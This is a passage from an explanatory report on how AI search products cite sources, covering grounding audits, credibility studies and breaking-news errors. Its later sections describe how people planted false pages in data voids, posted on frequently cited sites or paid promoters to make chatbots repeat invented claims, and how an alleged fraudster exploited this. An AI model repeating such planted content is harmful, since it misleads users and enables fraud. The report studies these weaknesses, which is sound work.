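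Health can't fully explain the difference either. It had the highest support rate of any category in Xu and colleagues' data, at 94.8%, though from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the difference to simpler questions and a different checker. The rule for which pages count as support may matter as much. A statement with the wrong link fails Agnoli and colleagues' test but passes Xu and colleagues' test if the right page appears elsewhere in the overview. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same overviews.

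Agnoli and colleagues' support rate also leaves out statements that had no citation to check. About a fifth of all statements were factual claims without a citation, and 9.4% of the overviews cited nothing. For the questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, 17.6% of overviews had no sources, compared with 6.4% for the least risky questions. Question length explains part of this. When the researchers kept only short, single questions, the overall share of overviews without sources fell to 5.8% and the link with risk weakened. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected cited at least one page.

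### Better answers with worse citations

Oumi ran the same questions before and after Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning their sources did not fully support them, rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%.

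The Star reports that Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it opened on 11 May 1986. The overview linked to three weak sources: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella with photographs but no opening date, an inexact travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. In another case, Google had a good source but still gave a wrong answer. It told the user that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to the Hall's own website, which lists him as a member.

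Facebook was the second most cited source in Oumi's audit and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 7% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. The difference is small and doesn't show that Facebook caused the errors, because Google would both make more errors and link to Facebook more often on questions that few good pages cover.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because Oumi had used SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that Google said contained incorrect information and did not reflect what people search for. The first objection does little to undermine the trend, since any errors in the test were there in both rounds. The second is stronger, because OpenAI wrote SimpleQA to be difficult for language models. A 9% error rate on it is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on everyday searches. The *New York Times* used the result to estimate that Google gives tens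 of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation appears to assume that all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year returned an overview, but only 13.7% of Xu and colleagues' searches did.

Neither objection explains why grounding got worse. The newer model may have retained more facts from training, so it answers from memory more often and then attaches links that only roughly match the answer. Abbas and colleagues saw larger models answer from memory more often in their experiments, but nobody outside Google can check whether this happened in AI Overviews.

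These audits are also all snapshots of a product that rarely gives the same answer twice. Xu and colleagues compared overviews for searches that trended on more than one day. Only 0.24% of the pairs cited exactly the same pages, and on average the two lists of sources had little in common. Sources for trending searches probably vary more than most because the news changes from day to day. Still, someone who repeats a search to check an overview may well get different sources.

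### Are the cited sites better than ordinary results?

Researchers usually measure the quality of an overview's sources by looking up each website in a database of credibility ratings. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and members of the public. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, while the ordinary results on the same page averaged 0.611. The overviews had the higher average in all 19 subject categories, although three categories had too few links to rule out chance.

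Aral and colleagues found the opposite. In their data, AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sites and significantly more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They show the gap in a chart but give no number for it in the text, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter to a reader.

The two teams searched Google for very different things. Aral and colleagues used 11,372 English queries. Nearly nine-tenths came from three research collections of questions that people had typed into Google, Microsoft's Bing or the question-and-answer site Quora. Two-thirds of their queries were phrased as questions, compared with 8% of Xu and colleagues' trending searches. Aral and colleagues simulated searches from 243 countries, whereas Xu and colleagues searched only from the United States. Aral and colleagues collected their results in late 2024 and between August and November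 2025, probably before Google moved the overviews to Gemini 3.

They also used a different database, Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets and other media for accuracy and political leaning. They merged its medium and low tiers into a single "low credibility" group, so a site that is occasionally careless counts the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. The database covered only about a fifth of the sites in their results, while Xu and colleagues' main scale covered 60% of the links in the overviews and 49% of the ordinary results.

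Xu and colleagues suspect that such broad categories hide real differences between sites. But when they repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's accuracy ratings, the overviews still scored higher, at 0.696 against 0.590. So the choice of database alone can't explain the disagreement, though merging the tiers might contribute to it.

In another check, they kept only sites that a third database also rated, and the overviews' lead on the original scale shrank from 0.122 to 0.008. When they instead kept only sites rated by a fourth database, which estimates reliability from the links between news sites, the lead was 0.005 on the original scale, and the fourth database's own ratings showed no clear difference. The average scores for both overviews and ordinary results were much higher in these smaller samples, which suggests that the samples left out many low-scoring sites, probably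 including social media. Unvetted posts and videos by users made up 41% of the links on the first page of ordinary results, but only 14% of the links in the overviews. The overviews' lead probably comes much more from citing less social media than from choosing better publishers.

If so, the disagreement with Aral and colleagues is easier to understand. A trending search about a football match or a celebrity returns many posts and videos, so the overviews can easily look better by comparison. Questions like those in the research collections probably return fewer. This explanation is untested, and even the finding about social media is disputed. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nick Hagar and Nicholas Diakopoulos that found more user-generated content in AI Overviews than in ordinary results.

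The comparison also depends on which ordinary results are used. Xu and colleagues' overviews scored higher than the first page as a whole, but lower than the first result or the top three. Most people look only at the top of the page, so for them an overview may replace slightly better sources. For this reason, Agnoli and colleagues compared each overview with the top five results. The overviews' sources scored lower on four of six criteria for health websites, such as whether a page discloses its funding and whether a qualified person wrote or reviewed it. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government services such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. They left out more than half of the top five results, even though overviews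 that cited anything had 8.5 sources on average.

To settle the question, someone would need to run both sets of queries in the same week and country, then score all the links with both databases, using only sites that both rate. They would also need to report the results with and without social media, and compare the overviews with the top three search results as well as the whole page. If the overviews did worse on the research questions and better on the trending searches, the choice of queries would explain the disagreement. If they did better on both, Google has probably improved its sources since 2025. Either team could rescore the other's links without running new searches, since Xu and colleagues have published their data and Aral and colleagues say they are releasing theirs.

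### Good sources do not guarantee good answers

In Xu and colleagues' data, source quality was largely unrelated to how well claims were supported. For example, overviews about sport cited slightly more credible sites than those about health (0.748 against 0.737), but claims about sport had only about average support, while those about health had the most.

Agnoli and colleagues added a third measure, the medical quality of the answers. HealthBench has physician-written lists of what a good reply to each question should include and avoid. For example, a reply might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The model GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. In an earlier set of examples, it had agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians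 agreed with each other.

The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores understate their quality, because nearly nine-tenths of the lost accuracy points were for omissions and the physicians had written the lists with longer chatbot replies in mind. By a more general standard, 93.4% of overviews contained no factual errors. In emergencies, 94.9% advised seeking care with the right urgency.

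But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had also listed specific mistakes to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made at least one. One such mistake was recommending a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Some of the overviews with these mistakes had passed the general check for factual errors, so a casual check can miss the errors that matter most.

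An overview's medical score had almost no relation to how well its citations supported it. Overviews that cited nothing earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with sources. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or out of line with medical consensus, that the model may rely more on its training than on the pages, or that it may write the answer first and find links afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. To do so, they would need to give Gemini the same questions without web search and see whether its answers got worse.

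In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI overview's advice included keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The overview therefore probably didn't repeat this advice from an unreliable source, at least not from one it cited.

A company can quickly change how it handles a medical subject. Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 1% of their Covid queries with an overview in 2024 and 66% in 2025. Those overviews displayed sources half of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. The sample contained just 74 Covid queries, but the researchers repeated them in many countries.

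### Assistants and claims that have already been debunked

Audits of assistants more often test subjects that attract misinformation. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. They asked about each claim in several ways, sometimes as a fact-checker who wanted to verify it and sometimes as a believer who wanted to confirm it. They used the assistants' ordinary websites with web search switched on, so they saw what a member of the public would have seen.

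| Assistant | Sources per chat | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

Most of the sources that were neither credible nor non-credible, such as social media, had mixed ratings. The percentages exclude unrated sites. Qwen Chat cited the largest share of these.

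Only about one in 50 of GPT-5's sources was non-credible, but because a typical chat had 20 sources, about one chat in seven included a disinformation site. The share of chats that repeated disinformation may be lower, since an assistant may cite a false page to refute it. A single bad link may also do little harm if the answer relies on the other 19 sources.

GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was highest on the war in Ukraine, at 4.6%. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sites on this subject, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. When the user posed as a believer instead of a fact-checker, GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perplexity's share barely changed.

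GPT-5's sources were much more credible in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons for longer before replying. In that mode, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% without it. GPT-5's overall average is close to the figure without thinking, so relatively few of the chats can have used the mode, and those chats may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the same model can use quite different sources depending on how long it reasons.

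These conditions were fairly favourable to the assistants. Every claim had already been fact-checked, and the two GPT models cited at least one fact-checking site in nearly nine out of ten chats. The researchers had reworded the claims so that an assistant would be less likely to find the exact article they came from, but other articles on the same claim were often available. A rumour that no one has fact-checked would be a harder test. Ordinary search also has trouble with propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test in which chatbots failed less often than search results did.

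### Campaign sites that look like local news

Partisan sources can mislead without stating anything false. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a reporter for the public broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT picked up websites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers. Google's products did not promote them.

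Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) summarises NPR's findings. One question put to ChatGPT was which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat. The digital security firm VisionHeight linked the ten to a larger group of 37. NPR could not find out who runs them.

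ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 of around 40 responses. The sample is small and covers one subject and one product, so the figure shows that the problem exists but doesn't give a reliable rate. McCann may well have published a detailed plan, but the reader couldn't see that the apparent newspaper covered no other candidate, which makes it a poor basis for judging whose plan was the most detailed.

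The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI found that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Because the 90% figure combines all three, it doesn't show how many answers relied on poor sources.

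Political leaning is separate from reliability, and the audits' findings on it are mixed. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary search results did. Khan and colleagues found that most of the larger models they tested favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. These findings can both be true, because the first study examined a whole search product across many subjects, while the second examined how a model chose among three articles about the same event.

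Most of these audits would probably have missed the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. A checker like HallOumi would pass any statement that the cited page supports, even if that page was written to praise McCann. Credibility databases cover established outlets, and the researchers who use them drop unrated sites from their averages. A website set up for one election is unlikely to be rated before voting ends. The reported shares of non-credible sources are therefore poor evidence of how often AI answers cite new sites built to deceive.

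## Can one person make an AI state a falsehood?

A journalist and a medical researcher have each published a harmless falsehood online, and each falsehood then appeared in AI answers from more than one company. This is a more direct test than auditing a real product, where the auditor has to wait for a deceptive page to turn up. If the invented claim is distinctive, an AI answer that contains it can only have drawn on the false page.

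### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and put it on his personal website. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes Germain as saying of the article, "Every word is a lie." His article claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. Germain put himself first, with seven and a half hot dogs. The other contestants were invented people and real reporters who had given permission.

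The idea came from Lily Ray, an expert on search engine rankings, who had told Germain that companies were already manipulating AI answers this way. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that calling himself the best technology reporter might have been unethical, so he looked for something sillier.

Within 24 hours, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Germain's text appeared almost word for word in the Gemini app and AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, but Germain's test doesn't show whether Claude judged the page more critically or its search hadn't found the page yet.

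An ordinary search might well have found the page too, since hardly anyone else had written on the subject. But as Germain pointed out, people who visit a website where a man ranks himself first will suspect he is biased. Someone who reads the same ranking in an AI answer has to open the link to find out who wrote it.

### Whether the answer lasted

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried the question after the BBC story came out, the AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When asked further questions, it mentioned a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain or link to his page or the BBC article. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of four famous technology journalists. When asked for real information, it attributed the story to a single misleading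 or humorous source and linked to Germain's page.

It is hard to know how much the companies contributed to this improvement. By then, the BBC article and the coverage of it had filled the data void with pages explaining that the contest was invented, so the same software could have given a better answer without being fixed.

If Google did fix something, the fix may have been narrow. Germain had also written a page about the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping. When the podcast host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for the subject during the interview, an AI Overview described two officers Germain had made up. It said that a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland directed traffic with hoops, and it praised a Miami officer for keeping three hoops spinning at once.

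Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain by publishing an article in which she won a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named him as champion. (Germain couldn't remember whether the answer came from Google or ChatGPT.) He thought the main reason was that his own claim now appeared on his site, in a few blog posts and in the BBC article, which had repeated it only to explain that it was false. If Germain is right, debunking a claim can help to keep it in AI answers, as one would expect from a system with a repetition bias.

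### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had tried something similar two years earlier. She taught students about language models and wanted a clear example of how text gets from the web into an answer. She and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition with sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, supposedly caused by looking at screens.

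Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the experiment, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's report in the journal *Nature*. In early 2024, the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. The server has since removed both papers.

Anyone who read the papers would have seen that they were a hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor the city it was supposedly in exists. One title included the words "a real BS design". The authors thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory, and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, among their funders. At least one of the papers contained the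 sentence "This entire paper is made up."

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers came in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that didn't mention bixonimania, rather than questions that named it.

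In another podcast interview, Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected the preprints to get into language models, and had also doubted that a few blog posts would be enough. She had designed the experiment mainly around training data, particularly the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected text from the web since 2007. Many companies use this archive to train their models.

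The dates suggest that much of what the chatbots said about the disease came from live search. The pages went up in early 2024 and the chatbots were describing the disease by April, whereas a company usually needs many months to turn newly collected text into a finished model. Two papers and two blog posts would also be a tiny share of a model's training text, but they could easily be all that a search for "bixonimania" returned.

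### The invented disease in a real journal

The hoax also fooled human readers. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition of the skin around the eyes. Its writers presumably had not read the work, or had read only a summary of it.

The citation made the claim look legitimate before any model repeated it. The preprint's acknowledgements mentioned the Starship Enterprise, but readers of the later paper saw a short statement of fact with an ordinary-looking reference. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing answers from before and after the paper appeared. The April 2024 answers do show that chatbots began describing the disease within months of the first posts.

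She and her team had consulted physicians and patients in advance to limit harm. She suspects that other researchers also cited the preprints and that reviewers caught the citations, though nobody can count the papers that were never published.

### A personal page and a scientific paper

Both falsehoods filled data voids, but the warning signs were different. Germain's article read like an ordinary light feature, and the main reason to distrust it was that the winner had published it on his own site. The preprints looked like research, with authors, a university, methods and funding, but the text itself gave reasons to distrust them. An AI system might have caught the first hoax by considering who had written the page, and should have caught the second by reading the whole document.

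The chatbots may never have received the sentence admitting that the paper was made up. For a question about eyelids, retrieval could have selected the description of the symptoms but not the admission in the methods section. The experiment couldn't show which passages the chatbots received, so a chatbot may instead have received the admission and ignored it.

There is little evidence that the chatbots repeated the claim because of its scientific format. Germain's page had no such format, yet its claims appeared in two companies' chatbot answers within a day, and bixonimania appeared in blog posts as well as preprints. Khurana and colleagues also found that a journal's prestige made no consistent difference to whether models accepted a claim. The format probably mattered more to people, since scientists cited the preprints and would not have cited a page like Germain's.

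Neither experiment shows how often such hoaxes succeed. Germain and Osmanovic Thunström each planted one or two false claims and reported that the hoaxes had worked. A hoax that no chatbot repeats makes a much weaker story, so the public is less likely to hear about failures.

### How often a planted page gets through

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured the success rate more systematically. They found or constructed 56 data voids in five subject areas, published one page for each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Of the responses, 31% used the planted page's content or linked to it, and nearly all of those did both.

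The rate rose to 42.3% when the researchers excluded the pages on the least visible sites, so those pages must have had little success. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited a planted page came with any kind of warning.

Guerra and colleagues also varied the tone of the questions. Sceptical questions lowered the success rate only slightly and produced slightly more warnings. The choice of assistant made no large difference either, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects. Questions that echoed more of the planted page's vocabulary raised the rate further. So did questions that encouraged a broad search with newer sources, even though asking for a broad search is otherwise sensible advice.

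Another team, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), got a higher rate by posting on sites that AI products already cited often. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, they first surveyed the sites cited by ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and several Chinese services. Many of the most cited sites let almost anyone open an account and post. When the researchers published an invented concept on such sites, eight of the ten products cited it within seven days.

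In a related test on little-covered topics, the researchers' own site went uncited for a week, even after 40 posts. Germain's site did much better, possibly because it belonged to a working journalist and existed before the experiment, but the two tests differed in too many ways to be sure. The contrast suggests that products often give a stranger's post the credibility of the well-known site it appears on, as Google's did with a joke on Reddit.

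Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to publicise a fabricated research topic. One AI search product was citing the firm's posts within an hour of publication. A person with no technical skill can therefore pay someone to attempt this, although a single purchase doesn't show how often such services succeed.

Assistants differ more when a question contains a false assumption. The search-marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand called Xarumei, gave it a website and asked eight AI products about it. Some of the questions referred to events that had never happened, such as a surge in Black Friday sales. According to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly in the first phase. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone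 maker Xiaomi. Copilot handled neutral questions but often accepted the false assumptions in leading ones.

### Questions that already have good answers

All of these tests used subjects about which little or no reliable information existed. Guerra and colleagues counted only questions that contained the planted terms. In their example, a parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. They did not test whether a page about Ulvexa would get into the answer to a broader question, such as which supplements are safe for children, where it would compete with many other pages. Liu and colleagues also do not claim that a publisher could reliably control any answer it chose.

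The bixonimania case suggests that chatbots are less likely to repeat a false claim when it competes with existing pages. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which thousands of pages discuss. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the likelier conditions and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Notopoulos's failure is consistent with this, since a handful of existing pages kept her article out. Chatbots also did well when NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested them on known state propaganda.

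The protection seems to come mainly from search ranking, because a false page on a well-covered subject has to outrank many others to reach the model. If it does, the model's own knowledge is a weak defence, as Abbas and colleagues showed with altered dates.

Having many pages on a subject doesn't prevent false answers if most of those pages come from people with something to sell. Germain cited a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of a given kind drew on a blog post by a company that ranked itself first. According to Gizmodo, Germain also found an AI answer that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects, and answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts that came from press releases. Much is written about these subjects, but independent comparisons of the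 companies may be scarce.

Even a thoroughly documented subject can have gaps. Sports sites list every player in the National Football League (NFL), but they have no reason to publish a page about a man who doesn't play in it.

### The supposed 49ers player

In August 2026 federal prosecutors in Oregon charged Daejon Love, 35, and an 18-year-old associate with wire fraud and conspiracy. They allege that Love met women through dating apps, posed as a San Francisco 49ers player or a rich Swiss property investor, and persuaded them to put money into nonexistent investments. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) puts the alleged takings at about $1.3 million from 26 identified victims. By 19 September the number of potential victims had passed 60, according to the headline of *Potential victims of 49ers imposter Daejon Love now exceed 60* (Florio, 2026). No court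 has yet ruled on the charges.

Love presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as a 49ers receiver who was out with an injury, which would have explained why nobody saw him play. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the search engines and AI they used "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player" because of his posts.

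Love then allegedly used the answer as evidence. In an Instagram post he later deleted, he shared a screenshot of an AI Overview that began "Daejon Love is a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers". The women who searched were practising lateral reading, but the AI Overview probably just repeated Love's own claim, so it gave them no independent check.

Guerra and colleagues assume that something has already prompted a person to search for the planted term. This is an obstacle for most hoaxes because few people would search for their subject. Practically nobody wonders, for example, which journalist can eat the most hot dogs. A fraudster who is dating his victims doesn't face this obstacle, because they have good reason to search for his name.

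The team's roster was a good source for checking Love's claim. One woman told the celebrity news site TMZ that she had used it to see through him (*Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast*, 2026). But a roster disproves such a claim only by leaving a name out, and a search for "Daejon Love" would tend to return pages that contain those words, most of which may have been Love's own. To answer correctly, the system would have had to work out that the roster lists every real player, fetch it, and treat the missing name as evidence.

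It is unclear how much the AI answers contributed to the losses. Prosecutors date the scheme from February 2022, more than two years before Google released AI Overviews to the public. They also describe a filmed signing of a fake contract, phone apps that displayed invented bank balances, and three-way calls with the supposed financial adviser. The document says that "some victims" searched and that AI "occasionally" backed Love up, which suggests the answers were one of several things that made the scheme convincing.

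### Fake shops

AI assistants also recommend risky websites in response to ordinary shopping questions. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

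Podqi has a commercial interest in these results, because the service it sells to brands seems more useful when AI shopping looks more dangerous. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* says the service scans marketplaces, social media and rogue websites for counterfeits and impersonators and automates the work of getting them removed. Podqi is a young company that had raised $3.2 million in its first large funding round when Axios (2025) covered it.

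The broad definition of a risky site covered shops posing as a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, according to Antipov (2026) in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Podqi also counted every answer that mentioned such a site, including warnings to avoid it.

But warnings were uncommon. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. So roughly one answer in 20 overall recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers with a risky site, but about 6% of all its answers still showed one without a warning.

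Errors were more common where there was little official information. The assistants gave risky addresses in 16% of answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites, and sometimes made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity described an unconnected site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. Someone who asks "What is this brand's website in Norway?" assumes that there is one, and if the brand has never opened a Norwegian site, an impostor's may be the only page that matches the question.

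A brand can also leave a void when it closes. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Its new owner, Next, did not keep the official website, and scammers put up copies of it. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended the fraudulent sites to people who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, an ordinary request that would have had a good answer a few months earlier.

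Abandoned addresses belong in Podqi's count for a similar reason. A dead link does no harm on the day an assistant gives it, but a fraudster may later buy the address and open a shop there. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a similar change. In 2025 the security company mostly found AI answers linking to unused addresses that the models had apparently made up. In June 2026 it ran nearly 3,000 searches for brands' pages on four AI products, and some of the links led to live sites that attackers controlled. Netcraft, like Podqi, sells protection against such sites.

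The share of answers that included risky sites fell from 12% in the first of Podqi's two test rounds to 7% in the second. Both rounds were in September, so either the products changed quickly or the results vary a good deal from week to week. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their accuracy and defences against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its high scores in independent tests and conceded that no system is perfectly accurate. Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not follow real shoppers, so it can't tell how many people opened the links or lost money.

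## What do assistants do with breaking-news rumours and state propaganda?

For the first few hours after a major event, most questions about it fall into a data void. Anyone with a phone can post a rumour immediately, while reporters have to wait for confirmation from sources such as an airline, the police or a ministry. An assistant that searches the web in the meantime may find little besides the rumour.

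The way people ask can make this worse. Someone who has seen a post blaming Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery may well ask why Ukraine bombed it rather than whether it did. The assistant then has to correct the false assumption before answering, and it may use the same assumption in its searches.

Assistants used to decline to answer many of these questions. In 2024 a chatbot would often reply that its training ended before the event, or that it didn't discuss the news. Live search now nearly always finds something to summarise, so chatbots rarely decline.

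### Grok and trending posts

Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok into the social network X, where many rumours start. Users can mention Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true, and its answer is public. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Only Grok cited individual X posts as sources. Some of those posts came from journalists at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and from influencers who often share its material.

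In April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game in Sacramento. Fans joked on X that he was throwing bricks, slang for bad misses. Grok, which summarised trending topics for X, turned the jokes into a news item about Thompson being accused of vandalising houses in the city with bricks, although any report of the game would have explained the posts.

A more serious case came in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Posts on X claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, and flown secretly to Iran. A screenshot in the posts, from the tracking site Flightradar24, showed a plane icon over Iran and a route of the Luxembourg airline Cargolux. Grok replied on X that the landing "suggests a secretive operation, likely involving military equipment or sanctioned goods". Perplexity's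 account also said the story was true, citing "multiple credible reports".

Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, checked a claim that flight data showed China had sent military aid to Iran. They looked up the flight numbers in Flightradar24's records and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, which Flightradar24 and Cargolux both confirmed. The *Telegraph* in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had both run the story. NewsGuard, which published Talbot and Olson's work, scores these outlets 75 and 100 out of 100, so a system that used only well-rated outlets could still have found the false story. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data showed that China had sent military aid, and six repeated the claim as fact.

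Grok has also rejected true information. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that Grok had described a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. The Metropolitan Police had shared the video, so Grok was contradicting a source with good reason to know what it showed.

### Before and after a fact check

In February 2026 Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims its reporters were checking. Just before publishing each article, the reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. Full Fact asked again after publication.

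The results, published in August, list 39 major errors from the first five months. Full Fact found 33 of these before its articles appeared. Grok made 23 of the 33, at least one of the Gemini models made 21, and ChatGPT made nine. The counts overlap because several models often made the same mistake. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the numbers can't be turned into error rates.

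Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Grok and ChatGPT claimed that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also named the street and said the footage matched a clip an Israeli outlet had posted in October 2024. A reader would probably take such details as a sign that somebody had checked the footage.

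Some answers debunked one falsehood and introduced another. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. It linked to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

The second round of questions produced six errors, five of them repeats from the first. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now answered correctly. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, but two other Gemini models still identified it as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer stated that he was not the mayor.

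Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time the fact checks were available, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day each rumour spread.

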